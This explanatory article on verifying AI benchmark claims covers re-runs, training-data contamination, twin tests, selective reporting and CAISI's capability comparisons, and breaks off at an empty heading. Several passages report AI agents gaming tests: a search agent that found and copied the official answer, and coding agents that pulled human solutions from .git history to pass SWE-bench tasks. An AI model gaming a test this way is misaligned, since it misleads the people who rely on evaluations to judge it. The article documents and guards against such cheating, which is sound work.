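The re-test used one harness and one type of rented GPU to run the original models and the further-trained versions on six mathematics tests. It ran the three smallest tests ten times each and the other three tests three times each. It used temperature and top-p values tuned for each model instead of the developer's values, so the set-up was new. This should have favoured the models, since each ran at its best settings.

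Here are some of the average scores for models built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on a larger model's worked solutions.

| Model | AIME 2024, % | AIME 2025, % |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, but the re-test found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR was the only model in this group with significant gains across the tests. The result for STILL-3 is less clear. Hochlehnert and colleagues count it among the failures, yet its 6-point gain on the 2024 exam is about 2.6 times the standard error from run-to-run noise. It gained only 1.7 points on the 2025 exam.

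The tests were precise enough to show other gains clearly. OpenThinker, which its developers trained on worked solutions without reinforcement learning, scored 30.5% on the 2024 exam and 26.0% on the 2025 exam, while its starting model scored 12.3% and 7.3%.

The choice of comparison also mattered. To make Oat-Zero 1.5B, its developers applied reinforcement learning to a base model (one not trained to follow instructions), which raised the score on the MATH-500 test from 51.7% to 73.5%. The gain was real, but Qwen, the base model's developer, had already released a version trained to follow instructions that scored 74.7%.

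### Comparing the answers one by one

Two average scores can agree by chance, and when they disagree, the averages don't show why. Batzner and colleagues re-ran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford evaluation suite with public records of individual answers, and compared the scores for each question.

On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the individual scores matched, and randomness in the models' answers could explain the rest. Two other benchmarks had stranger problems. On one, Entity-Matching, the official run and the new one used the same procedure but different questions, because a change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows. Even identical averages would therefore not have confirmed the published score.

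On a synthetic reasoning test, the official records for the model Pythia contained only blank answers, which the harness had scored as zero. In the re-run, Pythia gave real answers and scored low, but above zero. The published score was therefore too low, an error that a checker could easily miss if they expected errors only in the developer's favour.

Some smaller disagreements remained after Batzner and colleagues dealt with these cases. They point out that records like these can show a difference without showing its cause, especially when nobody wrote down how the model was run.

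### Reflection 70B

In September 2024 outsiders tried to reproduce the scores of Reflection 70B, a heavily publicised model, and couldn't. Matt Shumer, the founder of the startup OthersideAI, had announced it as the world's best open-source model. It was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with extra training to notice and correct its own mistakes.

Artificial Analysis tested Reflection and found that it did worse than the Llama model it was based on, according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024). Shumer replied that the upload to Hugging Face had gone wrong and that the public files mixed the weights of several models. He then gave a few testers access to a private version. Artificial Analysis got better results from that version but couldn't confirm which model it was using. New weights later uploaded to Hugging Face did significantly worse than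 the private version. Users also found evidence that Reflection's online service was sometimes passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A good score from a private service can't confirm a claim about an open-weight model, because outsiders can't tell what the service is running. The claim has to hold for the files that people can download.

About a month after the launch, Sahil Chaudhary, whose startup Glaive had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem. Shumer was an investor in Glaive. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) says Chaudhary blamed a bug in the evaluation code that mishandled responses from an outside service and inflated some scores. The corrected score on MATH, which uses competition problems, was 70.8%, down from 79.7%. On GSM8K, which uses school mathematics problems, the score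 fell from 99.2% to 95.2%, or about six times as many errors. Two other scores fell by 2 to 3 points, and two rose slightly.

Chaudhary also released the weights, training data and evaluation code, and denied that the service had used Claude. Yuchen Jin, whose company had worked to host the model, noted that Chaudhary claimed to have reproduced all but two of the original scores, but Chaudhary's own figures showed changes in at least four. A Reddit user suggested that a month was long enough to train a new model that matched his account.

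The bug can explain why some published scores were too high, but not why the first public weights did worse than plain Llama. A botched upload might explain that. The corrected scores were also self-reported, so they needed an independent check just as much. Shumer accepted that the model hadn't achieved the scores first reported.

### A gap that tools may explain

Sometimes the developer's score is fine but the comparison is flawed. MindStudio, a company that sells AI-building software, opens its post *What Is Benchmark Gaming in AI?* with an example meant to show that developers inflate their scores: Moonshot reported 50% for "Kimi K2" on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many fields, while independent testing found 29.4%.

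Moonshot's score table, which NVIDIA also publishes, gives Kimi K2.5 two scores, 50.2% with tools and 30.1% without. The tools were web search, a browser and a program for running code. Scores with and without tools aren't comparable, because a model with tools can look things up. The 29.4% is very close to the score without tools.

The 29.4% may have come from Artificial Analysis, which includes Humanity's Last Exam in its Intelligence Index. Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* reports Artificial Analysis's result for an earlier Kimi model and describes the exam as a test of reasoning without tools.

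If the 29.4% is K2.5's score without tools, the real gap is 0.7 points. If the tester also left out the questions with images, the gap would be 2.1 points, since Moonshot reports 31.5% without tools on the text questions alone. On an exam of 2,500 questions, most of them text only, chance could produce either gap.

This explanation is likely but not certain. MindStudio doesn't name the tester, and "Kimi K2" is the name of an earlier model, so the link to K2.5 depends on how closely the numbers match. The post mentions tool use as a possible cause of the 20-point gap. Unless someone can trace the 29.4% to a run with the same tools, the gap isn't evidence that Moonshot overstated its score.

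## Testing whether the model had seen the questions

If a model was trained on the test questions, its inflated score can still reproduce perfectly, because everyone who checks it downloads the same weights. Repeating the test only measures the inflated score more precisely.

A rough calculation shows how much memorising it takes. Suppose a model would get a share a of new questions right, and it has also memorised the answers to a share m of the test. Its score S is then

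S = m + (1 − m)a.

Heron-1, the invented model, scored 84% on the published science questions and 68% on new ones of the same kind. Solving for m, the share of questions memorised, gives (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5, so Heron-1 would have had to memorise half the test. Real contamination is more complicated, because a model can be trained on a question and still get it wrong, or learn a method from it instead of an answer. A checker therefore has to find out whether the questions were in the training data and, separately, how much they raised the score.

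### Searching the training data

The most direct method is to look for the test questions in the training data. The checker removes differences in spacing and capital letters, then searches for exact copies or long runs of words that appear in both.

Before publishing, developers can check whether their model was trained on benchmark questions. *Baszta* (2026) describes a classifier that flags unsafe text in Polish. Its developers searched their training data for the questions in six public safety benchmarks and found that they had trained on both the standard and adversarial test sets of PL-Guard. They reported results only for the four benchmarks that passed the search. None of the 520 items in their main benchmark appeared in the training data.

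A search for copies misses reworded or translated questions. *Soft contamination* looked for these in the training data of the open model Olmo 3 by comparing the meaning of texts. It found near-equivalents for 76% of a test set from the programming site CodeForces and for all of MBPP, a test of short Python programs. In controlled experiments, training on such near-equivalents raised benchmark scores by up to 22 points.

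Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders have to look for signs in the model's behaviour that it was trained on the questions.

### Asking the model to finish a question

A model that saw a test question during training may be able to recite it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested this on Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They gave the model the first 60% of each question, asked it to continue, and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly.

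| Model | MATH-500, % | AIME 2024, % | AIME 2025, % | LiveMathBench (May 2025), % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right final answer to 53.6% of MATH-500 questions when it was shown only the first 60% of each question. Llama got 2.4% right. On the same test with LiveMathBench, which is newer than the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen got 2% right.

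The comparisons with Llama and with newer tests are essential because a model can sometimes guess how a question ends. When Wu and colleagues showed the models 80% of each question, even Llama completed 17.8% of the MATH-500 questions exactly. But guessing can't plausibly explain why Qwen2.5's rate was 54.6% on MATH-500 and zero on newer tests, so it had almost certainly seen much of MATH-500.

That result doesn't show how much of Qwen's MATH-500 score came from memory. To investigate this, Wu and colleagues started with an unexplained finding from earlier research. Qwen's MATH-500 scores rose after reinforcement learning even when the rewards were random, while Llama's didn't. Either Qwen was so good at mathematics that almost any training helped, or the training helped it retrieve answers it had already memorised.

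To separate the two explanations, they wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 steps, so nobody could have trained on them in advance. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with 5 and 10 steps, correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards made its performance collapse.

This supports the memory explanation, but some of the difference could come from two other changes. Long sums with many decimal places are a different task from competition problems, and Wu and colleagues also had to change the reward to give partial credit for close answers.

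The finding affects many other models because developers often build on Qwen2.5 and report their gains on MATH-500. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) used a similar truncated-question test and also re-ran the original and further-trained models with equal budgets. Several widely reported gains shrank or disappeared, but the paper still concludes that the progress is real.

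A high completion rate is good evidence that a model trained on the questions, but a low rate is only weak evidence that it didn't. The model may have learned from a question without being able to recite it, or its developers may have hidden the traces. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* found that evading detection was "alarmingly easy" for reasoning models.

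### GSM1k, a twin test

When the training data is private, the most informative check is usually a twin test, a set of new questions that matches the old set as closely as possible. The classic example is GSM1k, which the data company Scale AI built in 2024 to match GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company made it.

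1. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps to solve. They didn't use language models. This produced 2,108 problems.
2. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. The team dropped every problem on which the two answers differed, leaving 1,419, and a quality review cut that to 1,375.
3. The team removed more problems until the answers in the two sets were about equally large, because models find big numbers harder. That left 1,205.

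They then tested how well the sets matched. Nineteen annotators tried to pick out the one new problem among four old ones and succeeded 21.8% of the time, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time. In a timed trial, 14 people solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

Another of their checks is less convincing. Two language models that had never trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, but one of them, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either, which is too few to show whether one set is harder.

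Here are some of the results, all from the same harness.

| Model | GSM8K, % | GSM1k, % | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4 | 90.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus (closed) | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |

The 8-point drop was the largest. Even Yi-6B-Chat kept more than four-fifths of its score, so the models that dropped most could still solve new problems, though fewer than their GSM8K scores implied. The strongest models of the time hardly dropped. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these models had learned school arithmetic well enough for memorised answers to make little difference. They point to Mistral's largest model, the only one in its family without a drop. The company is unlikely to have cleaned the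 training data for that model alone.

The drops for individual models are less certain than the overall pattern because they vary with the prompt. Llama 3 8B Instruct dropped by only 2.3 points with a different prompt. A DeepSeek mathematics model scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and higher on the new problems, but with the other prompt it scored 76.0% on GSM8K and 6.4 points lower on the new problems. A twin test therefore needs a sound set-up, as a re-run does.

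Contamination probably wasn't the only cause of the drops. Scores tended to drop more for models that predicted the GSM8K text better, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops even though it didn't predict the text especially well. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Developers can also inflate a score by training on similar problems, or by releasing whichever version of a model does best on the benchmark. The cause makes little difference to a user, since the published score is too high for new problems in every case, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether to accuse a developer of training on the test.

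A twin can also be too similar to its original to reveal contamination. *Soft contamination* reports that training on near-equivalents of some benchmark questions also raised scores on unseen questions from the same benchmark, by up to 22 points. The gains typically didn't extend to related benchmarks. A model trained this way might well pass a twin test, so a checker should add a test of the same skill in a different format.

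Twin tests are also expensive, and they work only until they are published, because developers can then train on them too. Scale AI paid its annotators about $180,000 for GSM1k and promised to publish the problems by June 2025 at the latest. CAISI keeps some of its tests private, which prevents developers from training on those.

Rewording the existing questions takes much less work. If a model does significantly worse on the reworded versions, it had probably learned the original wording. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) collects results from this and other methods for open-weight models. It lists most pairings of a model with a multilingual benchmark as contaminated, including all seven models tested on FLORES, a translation benchmark. But rewording leaves the answer unchanged, so a model that has memorised the answer may still match it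 to the reworded question.

### Separating difficulty from memory

When a benchmark has dated editions, a checker can easily compare a model's results on questions from before its training cut-off (the date of its newest training data) with its results on later ones. In the Qwen2.5 study, for instance, the models could complete some questions from the 2024 AIME but none from 2025.

Comparing scores in this way is riskier, because the newer questions may be harder. The release report for K2-Think, a model discussed below, gives AIME scores for twelve models, all of which scored between 1.5 and 12.5 points lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one. The 2025 exam may have been harder, or the developers may all have trained their models on the 2024 exam. It is impossible to tell which from the scores, because none of the twelve models is known to be free of contamination.

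A matched test helps by holding difficulty roughly constant. If the match is imperfect, the checker can estimate the remaining difference from other models:

excess drop = the model's drop − the average drop of the comparison models.

Heron-1's score dropped by 16 points on the new science questions while the comparison models' scores hardly dropped, so nearly all of Heron-1's drop was excess. If the comparison models had dropped by 10 points, the excess would have been only 6 points. That would be weak evidence of contamination, because the standard error of Heron-1's own drop is √(0.84 × 0.16/198 + 0.68 × 0.32/200), or about 4 points.

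The comparison models should be about as capable as the one being tested, and they must not be contaminated. Otherwise their scores will also drop on the new questions, making those questions look harder than they are, and the checker will wrongly clear the tested model of contamination. Guard models also do worse on new prompts than on published ones, and there too the new prompts may be harder.

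### K2-Think

K2-Think shows how contamination and unequal comparisons can together produce a headline claim. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi and the technology company G42 released the 32-billion-parameter open-weight model in September 2025. MBZUAI (2025) announced that the model outperformed leading reasoning models 20 times its size. The release report, *K2-Think* by Cheng, Fan and colleagues, gave the model an average of 68.0% on four mathematics tests, the highest of any open-weight model in the report's table.

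Researchers at ETH Zurich published a rebuttal that month, *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*. MBZUAI had trained the model on public datasets, so the researchers could search them for the test questions. They looked for approximate matches and found at least 87 of the 173 questions in Omni-MATH-HARD, one of the four mathematics tests. They also found about 22% of the problems in the coding test. The supplier of one training dataset had removed coding problems dated after October 2024, but MBZUAI's test included problems from as early as July that year.

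The overlap with Omni-MATH-HARD mattered most, because MBZUAI weighted its average by the number of questions. The other three tests, all from competitions, have 30 questions each, so Omni-MATH-HARD had 173 of the 263 questions and 66% of the weight.

| Model | All four tests, % | Without Omni-MATH-HARD, % |
|---|---|---|
| K2-Think, as reported | 68.0 | 81.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.2 | 85.4 |
| Nemotron 32B | 65.8 | 79.0 |
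| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.4 | 86.0 |
| K2-Think, one unaided attempt | 63.6 | 76.8 |

Without the contaminated test, K2-Think falls behind GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1, the two larger models that it matches or surpasses according to the release report.

The last row shows the effect of the unequal comparison. In the published results, an outside model wrote a plan for K2-Think, which then made three attempts, and another model chose the best one. The rival models answered without this help. Without it, K2-Think's average was the lowest in the table, even with the contaminated test included. MBZUAI published the unaided scores in the same report, but its headline comparison used the aided ones.

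The ETH researchers also objected that MBZUAI had run the GPT-OSS models at medium reasoning effort instead of high and used outdated versions of Qwen3. When they re-ran K2-Think on MathArena, their own set of mathematics contests, it ranked below GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek V3.1 and even the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B. They still considered K2-Think a competent model.

A revised version of the K2-Think report has the same table of scores, but MBZUAI changed its approach for the next model. MBZUAI's announcement, *K2 Think V2* (2026), describes the training data as fully decontaminated from the tests used to evaluate the model. The model card, also titled *K2 Think V2*, reports single-attempt scores averaged over 16 runs and leaves out Omni-MATH. These changes address the main objections, though only for the new model. The decontamination claim is also self-reported, but MBZUAI links to a dataset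 that outsiders can use to start checking it.

### Three Hungarian projects

Contamination can be harder to avoid in smaller languages, where developers have fewer tests and less text to choose from. *Made in Hungary* (Osváth, Molnár and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence for three recent Hungarian model projects and found a problem with each.

ChatPULI's developers put 7,344 prompts from HuLU, the main Hungarian benchmark suite, into its training data. They disclosed this and attributed part of the model's improvement to it, which makes this the easiest of the three cases to judge. The HuLU scores can't show how well the model handles new questions.

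Racka-4B's developers tested it on HuLU's public validation questions instead of the held-out test set that the official leaderboard uses. This removes the protection that a held-out set gives against contamination, though it doesn't prove that contamination occurred. It also means Racka's scores can't be compared with those on the leaderboard.

The OTP developers built two of their three tests from their own training text, one from forum comments and the other from news articles. They didn't report whether they had removed those documents from training. Even if they did, rival models would have been at a disadvantage, because only the OTP models had trained on similar text. Every model scored exactly 27.5 on the third test, so it couldn't distinguish between them.

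Osváth and colleagues then re-ran the models they could obtain. Racka's developers had reported an average of 45.4 on five translated benchmarks, against 45.3 for Qwen3-4B, the model they had adapted. In the re-run, Qwen3-4B led by 15.76 points. Different test settings, rather than contamination, explain this reversal. The original evaluation mostly prevented the models from reasoning before they answered, while the re-run used the settings that Qwen's developer recommends.

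ChatPULI did worse than its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on four of the five benchmarks, though another PULI model did better than its own base on four of them. The reviewers work at the research centre that released the PULI models, so they had no obvious motive to judge those models harshly. They couldn't test the OTP models because the developers haven't released the weights.

### Finding the answers during the test

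A model with search tools can easily find a test's answers while taking it, even if it never trained on the test. Many benchmarks are on Hugging Face with their answers, and users upload copies even when the original requires permission to download.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) examined the sources that three Perplexity search agents retrieved during tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents found a Hugging Face copy of the benchmark for about 3.4% of the questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA. In one case, an agent worked out an answer, found the official one and gave that instead.

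Questions with easily found copies might also be easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole of Humanity's Last Exam is only about half a point (0.034 × 15). That could change the order of two closely matched models, but it couldn't explain a gap like the 20 points between Kimi K2.5's scores with and without tools.

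The true effect may be larger, because papers, blogs and other sites also contain benchmark questions. Limiting the search to web pages from before the benchmark's release lowered scores further, though some of the excluded pages may have held legitimate information. The rates also vary between products. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools couldn't read the dataset previews there. Anyone who tests an open-weight model with search should therefore save the list of pages the model opens and check those pages for copies of the test.

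Coding agents can find answers without going online. Programmers have already fixed the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and a software project normally keeps a history of every change in a folder called .git. If a tester copies the whole project, that history may include the human solution. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* describes agents that recovered solutions this way, and through GitHub's command-line tool and its records of proposed changes. Epoch AI deletes all history later than the reported problem and blocks network access in its own tests, as described in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

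This kind of leak inflated the first published score of IQuest-Coder-V1, an open-weight coding model from early 2026. Its developer, IQuestLab, reported 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, IQuestLab had used outdated copies of the test environment in which the model could read later changes to the code. IQuestLab repeated the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%, or 26 fewer tasks solved out of 500.

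The correction also changed the model's rank. At 81.4%, it would have ranked ahead of the closed models Claude Sonnet 4.5 (77.2%) and GPT-5.1 (76.3%), but at 76.2% it was just behind both. Anyone who had re-run the test in the same outdated environment could have reproduced the higher score. Checking the agent's logs for commands that read the later history, or re-running the test with that history deleted, would have revealed the leak. The corrected score is also self-reported, so it still needs an independent run.

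## Looking for results the developer did not report

Selective reporting can give a false picture of a model even when every score the developer publishes is accurate, because other results have been left out. Re-running the published tests or searching for contamination will not expose the omission, since both only check the scores that were reported. The checker has to work out which results are missing and, where possible, produce them.

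### Five results out of ten

Suppose the developer of Heron-1 builds a successor, Heron-2, and tests both Heron-2 and its closest rival on ten benchmarks before launch. The numbers are invented for this example, and higher is better in every row.

| Test | Heron-2, % | Rival, % | Difference | In the release report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 86 | 83 | +3 | Yes |
| Competition mathematics | 91 | 85 | +6 | Yes |
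| School mathematics | 97 | 96 | +1 | Yes |
| Fixing software bugs | 73 | 69 | +4 | Yes |
| General knowledge | 84 | 83 | +1 | Yes |
| Rewriting programs | 44 | 58 | −14 | No |
| Abstract puzzles | 41 | 52 | −11 | No |
| Questions on long documents | 62 | 66 | −4 | No |
| Obscure facts | 48 | 53 | −5 | No |
| Harmful requests refused | 81 | 92 | −11 | No |

The developer can truthfully write that Heron-2 beats its rival on all five published tests, by an average of 3 points, even though it trails by an average of 3 points over all ten tests.

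Selective reporting can make one of two equally good models look better. Suppose their true abilities are the same on all ten tests, and each measured difference has a standard error of 4.5 points, as in the earlier example with 198 questions. The best five differences average about 0.74 standard errors above zero, so a developer who publishes only those five will show an average lead of about 3.3 points. Part of that lead would remain if the same tests were re-run, because some of it comes from which questions the benchmarks happen to contain.

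A checker can look for missing results before running any tests. The first step is to list the tests normally run on that kind of model before reading the release report, because the report's selection tends to look natural once you have seen it. The checker can also compare the report with the developer's previous release, and should ask why if a test in the last table isn't in the new one.

A missing score doesn't prove that the model did badly. Developers drop tests that every good model now passes, and some tests are expensive or unavailable to them. When a model's weights are open, a checker can run the missing test instead of guessing the result.

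### How often safety results are missing

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 is typical. CAISI assessed the model's overall capabilities, cyber capabilities, agent security and safeguards. Z.ai had reported benchmark results only for overall capabilities.

Not all of the omitted results showed weaknesses. The safeguard results were mixed, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at release. A customer might see that as a strength, but anyone worried about misuse would want to know it before the weights were public.

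In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US nonprofit, looked at how common such gaps are. They proposed four evaluation approaches (PE1 to PE4) to cover risks that tests designed for closed models miss, then reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. One family met all four standards, and most met none.

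Those risks arise mainly because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can also switch off any filter outside the model. A refusal score for the released version therefore doesn't cover the modified versions that matter most for misuse. To estimate the worst case, a developer would have to retrain the model for harmful purposes and test the result. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), such tests are uncommon, and it is still unclear how to do them rigorously.

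These three works overlap. Stephen Casper is an author of the RAND review and lead author of the paper on open problems, and the Singapore document cites both. The RAND count is stricter than it may seem, because a family that met none of the four standards could still have published ordinary refusal tests.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of a different kind of safety result. It draws on 186 release reports for open and closed models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It covers seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. It leaves out catastrophic risks such as biological weapons.

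For each topic, a source scored 0 if it reported nothing, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little detail about the method, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the result. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Privacy | All seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.18 |
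| DeepSeek | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.29 | 1.43 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

The developers' 0.77 and the outsiders' 2.64 aren't quite comparable. The study selected outsiders' papers because they covered one of the seven topics, whereas a release report scored zero for every topic it skipped. On the other hand, the 0.77 seems to include reports that developers published after release. The study's quarterly figures for the 186 release reports alone average 0.56, about halfway between "nothing" and "a vague mention".

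Reuel and colleagues also found that developers' reporting had declined, especially on environmental costs and bias. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. Environmental reporting clearly fell, from averages of 2 or more in some quarters of 2021 and 2022 to about 0.2 in the third quarter of 2025. The decline in bias reporting is less clear, because its average in that quarter was the highest since early 2023.

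The researchers interviewed ten people who worked for model developers, and some explained why results go unreported. One said that evaluations often ran only if they supported product adoption, affected business metrics or were legally required. Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies "just don't report anything". Others blamed a lack of staff or of usable tests, particularly for privacy. A missing result is therefore not always a sign of concealment, but at least some developers do leave out results because they would look bad.

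### What the comparison columns leave out

Outside evaluation could fill some of these gaps, but few release reports include any. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) randomly sampled 40 release reports for open-weight models and found third-party evaluation in only eight. That count is generous, since Mistral's report on its 7B model qualified by mentioning an independent human evaluation.

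Türkoğlu also checked where the scores for rival models came from. In 22 of the 40, the developer had copied some or all of them from other reports. The developer had re-run the rivals under one set-up in only eight. Copying is sometimes unavoidable, as when a rival's model isn't available to run, but it means that one developer's choice of which results to publish affects the next developer's table. If the rival never published a score on some test, its column is blank for that test, and the new developer has an easy reason to leave the row out.

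Two language models coded the reports, a third settled their disagreements, and a script confirmed that the quotations they relied on were real. No human has checked the coding, though the two models agreed well on these questions. The sample goes back to 2020, so it reflects older practice as well as current practice. It also covers only models whose documentation links to a paper, which leaves out the worst-documented ones. The true share of open releases with outside evaluation is therefore probably below one in five.

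### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two sets of tests

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, is the clearest measurement of how much the choice of tests matters. The model was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report. But it was about level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old, on CAISI's nine benchmarks.

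| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro, % | Opus 4.6, % | GPT-5.5, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience (science) | Public | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Public | 74 | 79 | 81 |
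| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (coding) | Private | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46 | 63 | 79 |

"Semi-private" means that a few outside parties may have seen the puzzles. V4 Pro falls furthest behind in the last three rows, which are tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported. In the first five rows alone, it appears to match Opus 4.6.

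DeepSeek couldn't have reported a PortBench score because CAISI built the benchmark and keeps it private, so that omission isn't selective reporting. The comparison still shows that a developer's table can be a poor guide to a model's general ability, whatever the reason for the missing results.

### What 200 points on CAISI's scale means

To turn nine scores into a lag in months, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from exam research that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. Here the students are AI models. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

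p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are then e^(θ − δ), so a given difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same amount on every task. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which 200 points multiply the odds by about three and 400 points by ten, so the odds ratio between two models with scores A and B is 10^((A − B)/400).

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error just under 30. The 199 points between the first two models give

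10^(199/400) ≈ 3.1.

Take a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, so that its odds are 1 to 1. The odds for Opus 4.6 are 3.1 to 1, and it should solve the task 3.1/(3.1 + 1), or about 76%, of the time. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek, which multiplies the odds by about 14. The same arithmetic for easier and harder tasks gives:

| If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task | Opus 4.6 should solve it | GPT-5.5 should solve it |
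|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 26% | 61% |
| 50% of the time | 76% | 93% |
| 90% of the time | 97% | 99% |

The bottom row shows why easy tests make the weaker model look closer to the stronger one. The difference in ability is the same throughout, but DeepSeek is only 7 points behind Opus on the easy task and 26 points behind on the middle one. A developer who wants a new model to look close to the leaders can do so honestly by reporting tests on which all good models score near the maximum.

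A single ability score is also a simplification. It ranks Opus 4.6 above DeepSeek V4 Pro, yet DeepSeek scored higher on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests. The overall lag therefore depends on the mix of tests. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning in the table, counts for as much as the three mathematics tests together. The only cyber test also gets a full share, although CAISI ran DeepSeek on just part of it and estimated the rest. With more weight on mathematics and science, the lag would have been shorter.

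### GLM-5.2

In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI found a smaller lag. It rated the model's overall capabilities as level with those of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and its cyber capabilities as level with those of Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

CAISI agreed with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, if coding includes cyber tasks. Z.ai had also claimed that the model's capability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for similar token use, but the PortBench results did not support this. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8. That 19-point gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GLM-5.2 was also well behind Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai named.

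GLM-5.2 was about 4 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-bench Verified, but 18 points behind on the private PortBench. It was 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, so the second part of Z.ai's claim looks too generous even without the PortBench result. Z.ai could fairly reply that it was describing results under its own set-up, and that CAISI's harness and budget tend to produce low SWE-bench scores.

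GLM-5.2 trails the best closed models by a wider margin on cyber tests, for which Z.ai's report had no comparable results. On ExploitBench, a model gets a real flaw in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' scripts and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 completed 21.4% of the possible steps, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

### Objections to CAISI's comparison

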